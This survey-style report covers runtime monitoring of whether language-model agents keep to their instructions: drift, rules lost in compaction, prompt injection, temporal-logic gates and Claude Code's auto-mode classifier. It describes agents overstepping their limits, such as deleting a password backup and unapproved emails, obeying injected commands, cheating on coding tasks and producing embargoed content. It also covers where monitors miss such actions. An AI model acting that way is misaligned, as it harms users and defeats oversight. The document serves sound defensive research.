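# Runtime checks on whether a language model is following its instructions

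## What does it mean for a running model to stop following its instructions?

A large language model produces text one piece at a time, computing each piece from the text before it, which is called the context. The context holds the model's instructions, the conversation so far and any documents the model has read. Many companies now run these models as agents, which means that software carries out the commands the model writes, known as tool calls, and adds the results to the context. An agent can answer mail, edit files or trade shares for hours without a person reading each step. Its instructions are only one part of the context, and the model can lose track of them, follow others instead, or do more than they allow.

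A runtime check tests whether a model is departing from its instructions while it works. An evaluation before release measures behaviour on prepared tasks, and a good result on those tasks is weak evidence of how the model will behave in a session that nobody prepared. The checked model is the one being tested, and the checker is whatever applies the test. The checker can be a program, a second model, a small classifier that reads the checked model's internal states, or the checked model itself. Most checkers work from the transcript, which records the session's messages, tool calls and tool results, as well as the model's reasoning if the operator keeps it.

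### Where instructions come from, and which prevail

The company that develops a model trains some rules into it. The business that deploys the model, its operator, writes a system prompt, a standing message that comes before the conversation. An airline's system prompt might include a task policy, such as requiring a supervisor's approval for refunds above a certain sum. The user then makes requests. Web pages, emails and files that arrive through tools may also contain text phrased as instructions.

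Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Instruction Hierarchy* that models gave system prompts, user messages and tool outputs much the same authority, like a computer that runs every program in kernel mode, with full access to the machine. They proposed ranking the system prompt above user messages, and user messages above tool outputs. A model should follow a lower-ranked instruction if it fits the higher-ranked ones, and otherwise ignore or refuse it. For example, if the system prompt sets up a car-sales assistant, the model should follow a user's request to speak Spanish but not an order to sell a car for a dollar. The researchers trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on examples of conflicting instructions, where the target was the answer it would have given if it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction. The model's resistance to system prompt extraction improved by 63%, but it also began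 to refuse some harmless requests.

Later work keeps the same ranking but refines how models are trained to follow it. *IH-Challenge* (2026) adds a separate developer message between the system and user messages, and pairs each conflict with a small program that grades the response. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) builds training pairs from two text-processing instructions by swapping which one comes from the system and which from the user. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) reviews earlier benchmarks and reports that just telling a model about the ranking achieves little, and that performance drops sharply when instructions conflict.

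The analogy with operating systems is limited because an operating system enforces privilege from outside the program it restrains. In a language model, the same network that reads a hostile email also has to apply the instruction hierarchy that would neutralise it. Following the hierarchy is a trained tendency, so it sometimes fails.

### Instruction drift

A user may ask for answers of at most 100 words and, thirty replies later, get answers of 300. This gradual loss of adherence over a long session is called instruction drift. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had pairs of chatbots talk to each other and found significant drift within eight rounds in LLaMA2-chat-70B and GPT-3.5. They traced part of the drift to attention decay, in which the opening instructions carry less weight in computing the next word as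 the conversation grows.

The effect persists in newer models. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) tested models in simulated 50-turn conversations. When the user stated a single constraint once, at the start, average accuracy fell by 26% between the first turn and the last. When the user added constraints one after another, up to three, it fell by 63%. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, lost up to 12% in the easier settings. The other ten were open-weight models, so the averages may overstate drift in the strongest systems.

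For agents the interesting quantity is what they do, and Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, found a neat way to measure it. Their agent manages a simulated investment fund. The system prompt sets one goal, say maximum profit, while emails and news items press for lower emissions without ever ordering a change. The researchers compute the share of the available budget that goes into goal-aligned stocks, φ_b in an undisturbed baseline run and φ_e under pressure, and define drift as

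GD = max(0, φ_b − φ_e).

An agent whose investments are 80% in line with its goal when left alone and 60% under pressure has a drift score of 0.2. With a plainly worded profit goal, four models from 2024 scored between 0.51 and 0.93. A more emphatic prompt reduced drift in all of them, and with extra supporting software Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text).

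In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the trading test on newer models. Apart from GPT-4o-mini, which was kept in for comparison, none drifted over 30 steps beyond minor fluctuations. But when the same models took over a session in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted, many continued in the wrong direction, and only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the settings. A direct test of the instruction hierarchy did not predict which models would resist. A good score in a session that starts fresh is therefore weak evidence of how a model will behave in one that has already gone wrong.

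### Instructions that vanish from the context

A model can also lose its instructions suddenly. A context has a maximum length, and as a session approaches it, the software around the agent typically has a model summarise the work so far, discards the original and continues from the summary. Engineers call this compaction. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to delete any until told. Before compaction, it deleted nothing in any of the 100 sessions. Afterwards, it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had omitted the instruction to wait. Restating that instruction reduced the number of sessions with unapproved deletions to 13.

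*Governance Decay* (2026) separates the effect of losing a rule from the effect of a long session. Agents violated the rule in none of the 90 cases where it survived summarisation, but in 38% of the 315 cases where the summary had dropped it. One model violated the rule 60% of the time when the summary omitted it, and restoring the rule to the same summary eliminated the violations.

More capable models also lose rules, but at different rates. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tracked three rules against cheating through long programming tasks. On average, the first summary omitted about one of the three rules, and the tenth omitted about two. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped 0.51 rules per summary, and GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.73. In 44 real coding sessions, summaries lost 6.2% of the requirements about what to build and 36.8% of the instructions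 about what to leave alone, which a checker needs to know. The researchers do not attribute the cheating they observed to the lost rules, as it began before the first summary.

### Displacement by prompt injection

In a prompt injection, somebody plants a command in material that the model will read, and the model obeys it instead of its real instructions, as though it came from the user or operator. In an example from Wallace and colleagues, a user asks an email assistant to read the latest message, which contains an order to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, and the assistant complies.

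McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026), who work at the security vendor HiddenLayer, measured in *IH-Benchmark* how often models side with the higher-ranked party when instructions conflict. Models did so 84.6% of the time on average when a user contradicted the system prompt, and 69.6% when tool output contradicted the user. Several models resisted unauthorised tool actions better than they resisted injected text that changed the language or factual content of an answer. A checker that covers only tool calls would miss those changes to the answer.

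### Overeager action

An overeager action serves the task but goes beyond what the user authorised. It happens without anyone attacking the model or hiding the instructions from it. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who casually asks for a folder to be tidied. Two of its five files are rubbish. Another is an old-looking backup that contains the only copy of the production passwords, and three of four coding agents deleted it.

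Under their definition, an action oversteps if the prompt authorises it neither explicitly nor by implication, and it either changes something or reads from a location on a list of sensitive ones. In roughly 7,500 runs on 500 scenarios, the product's design had the largest effect on how often this happened. OpenHands, which asks before continuing, overstepped in 0.2–4.5% of runs, depending on the underlying model. Three more permissive products overstepped in 5.4–27.7%.

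A side result may matter more for checking. Claude Code never overstepped on the paired scenarios when the prompt spelled out the permitted scope. When the researchers deleted only that paragraph, the rate of overstepping rose to 17.1%. The problem is in the limits users leave unstated, where a checker has no sentence to compare the action with. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) addresses this by asking a judge model about the user's "effective mandate", meaning what a reasonable user would think they had permitted. The judge scores from 1 to 10 how far the agent exceeded it and, separately, how serious the consequences were. One question for the judge is whether the user would be surprised or annoyed on reading the full list of changes, which is sensible to ask, though two honest reviewers could answer it differently.

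### Noticing a warning and proceeding

Agents sometimes continue a task after seeing a reason to stop. For example, an agent looks up a document, finds that two records disagree about which version is approved, and writes the briefing anyway. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on tasks where a reason to stop appears only partway through, when a tool breaks, evidence conflicts, or a risk emerges. Across 1,637 runs by 17 models, the agent stopped or asked a question in 62.6%. In 27.6%, the warning appeared in a tool result and the agent went ahead, with rates ranging from 17.5% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 38.1% for MiniMax M2.5. In another 8.6%, the warning never appeared, and in 1.2% the agent acted before it could have seen the warning.

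The 27.6% needs careful interpretation because it includes tasks whose only product is a report, where "going ahead" means delivering the report without flagging the problem. Also, "saw" means only that the warning was in the context, which doesn't prove that it influenced the model. Liu and colleagues call the pattern a compliance failure rather than a failure of awareness, and individual transcripts support that reading better than the overall figure does. In one transcript, GPT-5.4 repeated a label marking a document as confidential and embargoed, then produced the protected content.

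In *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, Kruthof (2026) also found evidence of a gap between restating a rule and following it. He asked models to write research proposals under fixed constraints, then pressed them over several turns for more novelty and more components. In side conversations, the models restated the constraints almost perfectly while their proposals departed from them. With Claude Opus 4.6 as judge, the share of runs with a correct restatement but a non-compliant proposal ranged from 7.9% for GPT-5.4 to 93.4% for Llama-3.3-70B. With GPT-5.4 as judge, the range was 42.1% to 98.7%. Most cases under the Opus judge involved constraints that were stretched rather than broken. The gap therefore seems real, but its size is very uncertain.

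### The parts of a runtime check

Every runtime check makes an observation, compares it with a reference, decides whether the two agree, and has some available response. The apparatus that Qu and colleagues built for their experiment illustrates these parts, although it only keeps records. A small program intercepts the commands that an agent sends to the computer's shell. Agents also read and edit files through internal tools that bypass the shell, so the apparatus also collects the agent's own event log and takes snapshots of the file system before and after. It compares all this with a list of what the task permits and applies fixed conditions to determine whether a violation occurred. In deployment, the response could be to block the action, ask a person, restore a lost instruction, end the session or raise an alert.

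A checker needs its own copy of the rules. If it reads them from the checked model's current context, it will miss any that compaction has dropped. Wang and colleagues tried something similar for the model itself. They extracted users' conditions, stored them apart from the summary and appended them after each compaction, which kept over 90% of them. For overeager action, no complete copy of the rules exists, so the checker has to infer one.

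Checks also differ in when they run. A gate is a check that an action must pass before the software carries it out. A session monitor reads transcripts during or after the session and raises alerts. The difference matters most when an action cannot be undone. In tests by Liu and colleagues, seven of the models cancelled a flight and only then pointed out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. An alert at that stage would come after the traveller had already lost the seat. However, checking afterwards can reveal a pattern across a whole session that no single step shows, and the work doesn't have to wait for the check.

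### Recall and false positives

Two numbers describe how well a checker decides. Recall is the share of real departures that it flags. The false-positive rate is the share of compliant cases that it flags wrongly. Kruthof supplies a small count, from 109 proposals that both human raters and a judge model assessed, where a score of 2 or less out of 4 from the judge counts as a flag:

| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
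|---|---|---|---|
| Humans found a violation | 5 | 25 | 30 |
| Humans found none | 2 | 77 | 79 |

Recall is 5/30, or 16.7%, and the false-positive rate is 2/79, or 2.5%. Neither figure means much alone, because a checker could get perfect recall by flagging everything or avoid false positives by flagging nothing. Raising the cut-off to 3 would catch at least as many violations, but it would also wrongly flag at least as many clean proposals.

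The problem is worse when departures are rare. If an agent took 10,000 actions, 10 of which were departures, and this judge's rates carried over, the judge would catch one or two of the departures and raise about 250 false alarms.

Detection depends as much on the kind of violation as on the checker. The judge that Canaverde and colleagues chose, GPT-oss-120B, detected 98.8% of violations in a trial and wrongly flagged 11.5% of compliant answers. Those violations came from models instructed to break one explicit constraint on form or style. A research plan that gradually and inconspicuously exceeds its budget is much harder to detect, so the recall measured in the trial should not be assumed to apply to it.

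### Anderson's reference monitor

Computer security has an older standard for such mechanisms. In a 1972 planning study for the United States Air Force, James P. Anderson described the reference monitor, which allows or refuses each attempt by a program to use data or a device. He required that it be impossible to bypass, tamper-proof, and small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

It is hard to build a check on a language model that covers every action, is tamper-proof and is small enough to verify. A check that intercepts only shell commands misses what an agent does through its internal file tools. A checker that reads text from the checked model or from the web is hard to make tamper-proof, because that text may itself contain instructions. A second language model is too large to verify, because nobody can work through billions of parameters and establish what the model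 will do on every input. A short program is small enough to verify, provided it can express the instruction.

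## Which instructions can be checked by fixed rules?

Some instructions are exact enough to turn into a short program. "No refund before the return is verified" concerns two events and their order, and both events leave a record when an agent calls its tools. Engineers were checking ordinary software against requirements like this long before language models existed, a practice called runtime verification. An engineer writes the requirement as a formal property, which is a statement that is either true or false of any sequence of events. A program called a monitor then tests each new event against the property. The monitor keeps its own copy of the rule, which compaction and injected text in the model's context cannot change.

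### The refund rule as a machine

The refund example comes from *Agents as Software* (Barke and Murali, 2026), an essay on applying programming-language research methods to agents. A shop's agent looks up order 4821, checks the returns policy and requests a refund. The customer hasn't sent the item back yet, so the monitor blocks the request, and the agent then asks for confirmation of the return. This is an illustration, not an experiment, but it is small enough to work through in full.

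Past-time temporal logic is a notation for statements about what has happened so far. In it, the rule is

G(refund → O verified).

G means "at every step", and O means "once". O verified is true if verification happens now or happened at any earlier step. So whenever the agent requests a refund, verification must have happened by that step. Because O depends only on the current and earlier steps, the monitor can decide whether the agent has followed the rule as soon as the request arrives.

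The monitor doesn't need to store the whole session either, since only one fact about the past matters. It can be a machine with two states, "unverified" and "verified", which starts in the first. A verification event moves it to the second, where it stays. A refund request gets a refusal in the first state and approval in the second, and all other events change nothing. Here are a violating and a compliant session:

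| Step | Violating session | State after | Compliant session | State after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Look up order | unverified | Look up order | unverified |
| 2 | Check returns policy | unverified | Check returns policy | unverified |
| 3 | Request refund: block | unverified | Verify receipt of return | verified |
| 4 | | | Request refund: allow | verified |

The machine is designed to stay in its first state after the blocked request. Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, considers a monitor that enters a permanent violation state after one bad request. If the policy is to block on every violation, that monitor will also refuse later legitimate requests. A gate works better if it judges each request on the relevant history and a separate audit log records failed attempts.

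A two-state machine can track only one order. A shop needs a separate machine for each order, or the arrival of one parcel would allow refunds on all of them. Ferrando tested this mistake with a rule that an agent may report on an incident only after approval for that incident. When he removed the incident labels from the monitor's input, the monitor allowed a report on incident B after an approval for incident A.

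What counts as "verified" also matters. If the model's own statement that the parcel had arrived were enough, a mistaken or manipulated model could unlock the refund just by saying so. In Ferrando's set-up, only a completed call to the approval tool moves the machine to its next state, and a claim of approval inside a request has no effect.

The O in the refund rule never expires. That works for a parcel, but not for a calendar, because somebody's availability can change. Barke and Murali describe an agent that checks availability early in a conversation and books the meeting much later, when the answer may be out of date. Ferrando uses a bounded version of O, which requires an approval to have occurred within the last six steps. The verdict then depends on which events count as steps. If an engineer filters routine events out of the log to save work, an old approval will look more recent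 than it is.

A rule can also require something to happen within a time limit. *MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025), which describes a framework from researchers at the bank Barclays, gives the example of a bank transfer that a manager must approve within 60 seconds. The request moves the machine to "pending approval", and the machine reports a violation if the time runs out. The money may have gone by then unless other software holds the transfer until it is approved. The paper claims that late log entries can cause missed violations but never false alarms. This seems to conflict with the example, because the machine would report a violation if the manager approved in time but the approval reached the log late.

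Many other instructions have the same form. Barke and Murali list rules against using a permission after somebody has revoked it, sending out material derived from a confidential source, and exceeding a budget. The budget rule needs a running total, because ten purchases can each be within the budget but together go over it.

### AgentSpec, a rule language for agents

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language for writing such rules. Each rule names a trigger, some conditions and a response. In the first example, the trigger is a money transfer, the condition is that the recipient is not a family member, and the response is to ask the user. A trigger can be an action that the agent is about to take, a change in its surroundings or the end of the task. If all the conditions hold, the software can stop the agent, ask the user, carry out a predefined action, or tell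 the model to re-examine its plan. The last response leaves the decision to the model being checked. Evaluating the conditions took less than three milliseconds on average, in runs that lasted about 10 to 25 seconds.

Wang and colleagues tested the rules on three kinds of agent. One, a coding agent, received 750 risky requests in 25 categories and wrote code for 422 of them. The rules flagged 333 of those programs, or 79%. The researchers report over 90%, but the counts support that figure only if two categories, with 58 programs, are excluded. In those categories, the agent's code turned out not to contain the requested flaw. Most of the remaining misses were in one category, side-channel vulnerabilities, where the rules flagged 3 of 25 programs. The researchers judged 58 of the 333 flagged programs harmless on inspection and let them run.

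With the rules in place, a simulated household robot carried out none of the hazardous tasks, compared with up to 79% of those in a category before. Its success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. In eight driving scenarios that had involved traffic violations or unfinished journeys, the rules prevented the problem every time.

The researchers had written these rules by hand from descriptions of the very risks they were testing. The results therefore show that the language can express known hazards, and they are weak evidence about hazards that nobody listed. A second experiment is more informative on that point. OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules, with a tenth of the coding and household cases as examples, and then faced the rest. Its rules stopped 87.3% of the risky code and prevented five of the eight driving problems, for which it had seen no examples. For the household robot, Wang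 and colleagues report a recall of 71.0% and a precision of 95.6%, precision being the share of flags that are correct. (They also describe the 95.6% as the share of risky cases stopped, which cannot be right if recall was 71.0%.)

Some of the generated rules were too broad and others were too narrow. When asked to prevent dangerous pouring, o1 wrote a rule that banned all pouring, so the robot could no longer water a houseplant. One of its rules about heating failed to catch a kettle full of wine. In the coding tests, its rules tended to protect only the sensitive files named in its examples. A program will apply a badly drafted rule as reliably as a good one, so somebody still has to read the rules before relying on them.

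### Event order and content need different monitors

A rule can also fail because its monitor receives the wrong information. Ferrando gives an example of an agent that repairs a computer system and sends a report about it. One monitor tracks the order of events. It requires a recent approval and a recent backup point before a repair, and it rejects any report labeled "secret". The other monitor checks that the report's destination is on an approved list and searches the report's text for a particular marker of secret content.

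He ran seven scripted sessions containing 6 unsafe requests and 28 safe ones:

| Active monitors | Unsafe requests carried out | Safe requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 0 |
| Event order only | 2 | 0 |
| Report content only | 2 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

The order monitor could not check destinations, so it missed a report sent to an unapproved one. It also missed a secret report that carried the wrong label. The content monitor caught both, but it had no record of the session, so it let through one repair without approval and another with an approval that was too old. No language model chose the actions, and Ferrando constructed the sessions so that each monitor would miss something. The zero in the last row therefore does not show how often two monitors would be enough in practice.

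Ferrando also lists the conditions under which blocking prevents harm. Every action with an effect must pass through the gate, as Anderson required of his reference monitor. The gate must check requests one at a time against an up-to-date history, because otherwise two purchases sent together could each fit the budget but jointly exceed it. The gate must reject every request that would break the rule, and the action must not run if the gate rejects it or crashes. If any of these conditions isn't met, a forbidden action may go through even if the rule is correct.

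### Estimating the risk ahead

The gates described so far act only when a request breaks a rule, which can be too late if the trouble builds up gradually. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt, Wei and Sun, 2025) gives the example of a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. Going to the front door for a parcel doesn't break the rule at first, but it makes a breach more likely.

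ProbGuard estimates how likely one situation is to lead to another. An expert first chooses a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen, and each combination of answers is a state. The software then counts how often one state followed another in past sessions. If the robot was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times, and the stove was on at the next step in 31 of them, the estimated probability of that change is 31/184, or about 17%. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the chances of the next state depend only on the present one.

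Suppose that from the present state the next step leads to an unsafe state with probability 0.1, finishes the task safely with probability 0.6, and returns to the same state with probability 0.3. Let x be the chance of ever reaching the unsafe state. The session can get there directly, or it can repeat and face the same chance x again, so

x = 0.1 + 0.3x,

which gives x = 0.1/0.7, or about 0.14. The possible repeats have raised the risk from 10% to 14%. If the operator tolerates at most 10%, the monitor should intervene. The ProbGuard researchers use the same figures in an illustration of their own, where the probability of staying safe is 0.86 and the required minimum is 0.9. The software then adds a warning to the agent's prompt, and in another mode it stops the agent.

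They tested both modes on a simulated household robot run by GPT-4o-mini, after learning each chain from 30 recorded sessions:

| Response | Required probability of staying safe | Unsafe behaviour | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

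The strictest setting nearly eliminates unsafe behaviour, largely by ending sessions before the robot can do much. Warning the model seems better here, although it depends on the model following the warning.

The driving tests, run on Apollo, software that is not based on a language model, show a similar trade-off. ProbGuard gave some warning before every violation, by as much as 38.7 seconds. The 38.7-second warning came from the strictest of three settings, which also raised an alarm in every safe scenario. The most lenient setting raised no false alarms, but its warnings came between 0.01 and 15.8 seconds ahead, and the shortest of these are too short to be useful.

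Thirty sessions is also very few for estimating rare events. A step that goes wrong once in a hundred times has about a three in four chance of never going wrong in 30 attempts. The household version adds one imaginary occurrence of every permitted move so that unseen moves are not treated as impossible. In a state with 30 recorded visits and three permitted moves, an unseen move then has an estimated probability of 1/33, or 3%. Estimates for rare hazards therefore depend more on this added count than on what the robot did. The ProbGuard researchers calculate that a formal guarantee for the household chains would take between 530 and about 100,000 sessions.

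### Learning the machine from past sessions

ProbGuard still needs an expert to specify which facts matter and which states are unsafe. *Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) builds a state machine from the records alone. It reduces each message to a label such as "search" or "edit", creates one state for each label, and records which labels follow which. On SWE-agent, a system that repairs software, the monitor mainly checks for sessions that keep repeating the same steps. It flags a session, on average, about a third of the way through.

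This monitor caught 95.5% of failing runs with a precision of 85.9%. However, 84.3% of the runs in that collection failed, so flagging every run would have given 84.3% precision and perfect recall. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that flagging everything scores slightly higher on F1, which combines precision and recall (0.914 against 0.904). Their figures imply that the monitor also flagged about 84% of the runs that succeeded. A stricter rule based on a single measure of looping caught 45.1% of failures at 95.6% precision. If the same share of runs failed, it flagged about 11% of the successful ones, which an operator might accept to save computing time.

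These monitors predict whether an agent will fail at its task, not whether it will disobey instructions. An agent can follow every instruction and still not fix the bug. It can also fix the bug after editing files that the user told it to leave alone, and a monitor trained on success and failure would learn to classify that session as a success. One of the collections, ATBench, comes closer to measuring disobedience because its labels mark whole sessions as safe or unsafe. On ATBench, a classifier with features from the state machine ranked an unsafe session above a safe one 89% of the time, but it had access to the complete session.

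Cho and colleagues also ran their own version of ProbGuard on five collections, without any expert-chosen facts. On average, it ranked a failing run above a successful one 64% of the time, compared with 82% for their method. ProbGuard was not designed to run without those facts, so the comparison mostly shows how much it depends on the expert.

### What the rules leave out, and what permissions can add

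A rule checks only the behaviour that somebody thought to formalise. In one of Barke and Murali's examples, a rule requires an agent to answer each email from a certain sender unless it comes from a no-reply address. An agent that reads the email, leaks a password and then replies still satisfies the rule, because the rule covers only reading and replying.

Fixed rules are also limited by what the event log records. Ferrando proves that if two sessions look the same to a monitor but call for different verdicts, the monitor cannot judge both correctly. For example, the coding agent that was asked to tidy a folder deleted the only copy of the production passwords. If the log records only that the agent deleted a file, a monitor cannot distinguish this from deleting real rubbish. Adding file names and contents would help, but no event in the log shows what the user meant by "tidy", so a fixed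 rule cannot check an instruction to stay within what the user meant. A second model could judge this, but it might be wrong, and the check would no longer be a fixed rule.

Software can limit what an agent is able to do without understanding what the user wants. Barke and Murali suggest forbidding everything that the operator has not expressly allowed. An email agent permitted only to read and answer messages should not open a connection to another server for any reason. The software that carries out tool calls should enforce these limits, rather than the model itself. One of AgentSpec's household rules already works this way. It lists the things a robot may pour water on, which rules out a laptop without anyone having to foresee that case.

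The reply works best for actions that the job never requires. But the email agent needs to send answers, and it could put the password in one of them. The tidying agent needs to delete files from the folder that holds the backup. An operator could let it move files to a recoverable bin but not erase them. The agent would still have to guess what counts as rubbish, but a wrong guess would do less damage.

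## How can a second model approve or block each action?

Coding agents used to pause before a risky command, show it to the user and wait for approval. The user had to compare the command with the original request and judge, for example, whether "tidy this folder" covered deleting an old backup inside it. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each introduced a feature that has a second language model make this judgment instead. Anthropic released auto mode for its coding agent, Claude Code, in March, and OpenAI released Auto-review for its agent, Codex, in April.

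### Approval by people

Users approve nearly every action they are asked to review, although they know what they meant and so seem better placed than a second model to check it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026), an engineering post from March, reports that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), from August, puts the figure at 97%. Most commands are harmless, so a careful reviewer would approve most of them too. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, which suggests they read plans more closely than prompts, although a plan also gives them more to disagree with.

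Developers who carefully review an agent's code may still approve its actions without a close look. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of the 105 who said they carefully review most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without a close look, such as running a privileged command or reading a file of secrets. The figure for the other developers was 67%, and the difference was not statistically significant. Developers who knew of a security incident or worrying practice involving agents were more likely to approve actions without a close look (70%) than those who knew of none (43%). That association held after the researchers adjusted for how long and how often the developers had used agents. These figures are all self-reported.

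People also seem to review less carefully with practice. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) compared people's earlier and later reviews of pull requests (proposed code changes) written by AI agents. The approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, while reviewers put less effort into comments. Approval of changes written by humans fell over the same period. This is indirect evidence of approval fatigue, the habit of clicking "approve" without reading, because some of the rise may reflect trust that the agents had earned, and reviewing finished code differs from answering permission prompts.

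Even an attentive user may not have enough information to judge an action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt didn't describe what the command would do (a few reports must involve both). A prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever the script contains.

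Users also write rules to avoid the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had created a rule that approves some shell commands in advance. Anthropic counts 5% who allow every shell command and another 43% who allow anything run through an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) found that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI did the same. One configuration file pre-approved a command that starts another Codex session with its safeguards off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began with permission prompts disabled altogether. Without a second model, these users would realistically have no check on the agent's actions.

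### How auto mode handles a command

In one case from Anthropic's internal incident log, a user asked Claude to "clean up old branches". A branch is a parallel version of a project's code. Claude listed the branches on the shared server, picked those matching a pattern and issued a command to delete them. Auto mode would have handled this in several steps.

The list of branches arrives as a tool result. Before it enters the agent's context, a detector on Anthropic's servers scans it for text that looks like an attempt to take over the agent. If the detector finds any, it leaves the text in place and adds a warning to treat that text as suspect and keep to what the user asked, which helps only if the agent follows the warning.

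When the agent issues the deletion command, the software first applies fixed rules. It lets through tools that can only read, commands the user has allowed with a narrow rule, and edits to files inside the project folder, which the user can inspect later in the project's change history. While auto mode is on, the software suspends rules as broad as "allow anything in Python", because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the classifier. Deleting shared branches fits none of these exemptions, so the command goes to the classifier.

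The classifier is a language model. It was Claude Sonnet 4.6 at launch, and Anthropic's documentation page *permission modes* now lists Sonnet 5 as the default. In the first stage, the classifier outputs a single token, yes to block or no to allow, under instructions to err on the side of blocking. Most commands get a no and run immediately. After a yes, the same model receives the same input with a new final instruction to reason in writing before deciding. Because only that instruction changes, the second stage can reuse nearly all of the first stage's computation. In the branch example, the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user might have meant only the branches on their own machine. Anthropic says auto mode would block that deletion.

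The classifier's instructions contain more than twenty default rules on what to block, some exceptions, and guidance on recognising the user's consent. The classifier treats anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. A question such as "Can we fix this?" doesn't give permission to fix anything. The classifier also has to judge a command by what it would do, so if the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier evaluates the script's contents. Customers can adjust the rules and list the servers and repositories they trust. Anthropic later added some prohibitions that no request in the conversation can lift, including one on sending code or secrets to outside parties.

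An agent can hand part of a job to a subagent, a second session that takes its instructions from the first agent. A gate that looked only at the subagent's session would treat those instructions as the user's own, and so treat everything in them as authorised. Auto mode therefore checks the task when the first agent hands it over, and can refuse it. It checks again when the results come back, in case the subagent was hijacked by something it read. If this second check flags a problem, it only adds a warning to the results.

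### What the classifier doesn't read

In the March design, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The software removes everything the agent wrote to explain itself because, according to Anthropic, the agent could otherwise talk the classifier into a bad decision, for instance by claiming that the user had implicitly approved the action earlier. An agent could do this without malice, since an overeager agent may well believe its own justification, and a second model that reads that justification before judging the action may come to agree.

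The software also removes tool results, because injected instructions enter a session through them. Suppose a file contains an instruction to send the project's passwords to a web address for "validation", and the agent follows it. The classifier receives the agent's command but not the file. It can still block the command, because the user never asked for passwords to be sent to an outside address.

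Because of this choice, the classifier often can't determine where a detail came from. If an agent tries to cancel job abc123 and the user never mentioned that ID, the agent may have looked it up correctly or made it up. The evidence is in the tool result that the software removed. Anthropic accepts this limitation in return for protection against injection. It also found in tests that adding the agent's messages and tool results made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions. Showing it only the tool calls gave the fewest misses, but it then blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. Anthropic publishes no figures for either variant, so outsiders can't judge how close the choice was.

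Some of the missing information can come from a source other than the agent. Before running a command that would discard unsaved work, Claude Code now checks for such work itself and passes the result to the classifier. It also looks up whether an upload's destination is public. This kind of information seems to help. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested auto mode with synthetic attacks, and Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more information about its surroundings. After the changes, the share of attacks missed fell from 12% to 7%. On a set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the revised classifier caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught.

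The classifier also relies on the transcript for any limits the user sets during the session. If a user writes "don't push", meaning that the agent should not upload its changes, the classifier blocks uploads until the user lifts the ban, even if the agent thinks a condition for lifting it has been met. The software doesn't store the ban as a rule, so the classifier has to find it in the transcript at every check. Anthropic warns that compaction can remove the message that contained it. The agent and the classifier would then both lose the instruction, much as the email agent described earlier lost its instruction to wait. For a firm guarantee, Anthropic advises writing a fixed rule.

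### Misses and false alarms

The March post reports how often each stage was wrong. The miss rate is 100% minus recall.

| | False alarms, real traffic (10,000 actions) | Misses, real overeager actions (52) | Misses, synthetic data theft (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage examines only the actions that the first has flagged. It can't catch anything the filter let through, so it can only lower recall. By these figures, it cleared about 95% of the false alarms, but also about one in nine of the overeager actions that the filter had caught. Without the second stage, the gate would interrupt roughly one harmless action in twelve, and users would soon turn it off.

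The 17% is the figure closest to the subject of this report, but it corresponds to only 9 misses in 52 cases, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. (The 6.6% isn't a whole number of cases out of 52, so it may be an average over repeated runs.) The sample also includes only actions that an Anthropic employee refused or somebody flagged afterwards. It leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed, which may be harder for a classifier to catch too.

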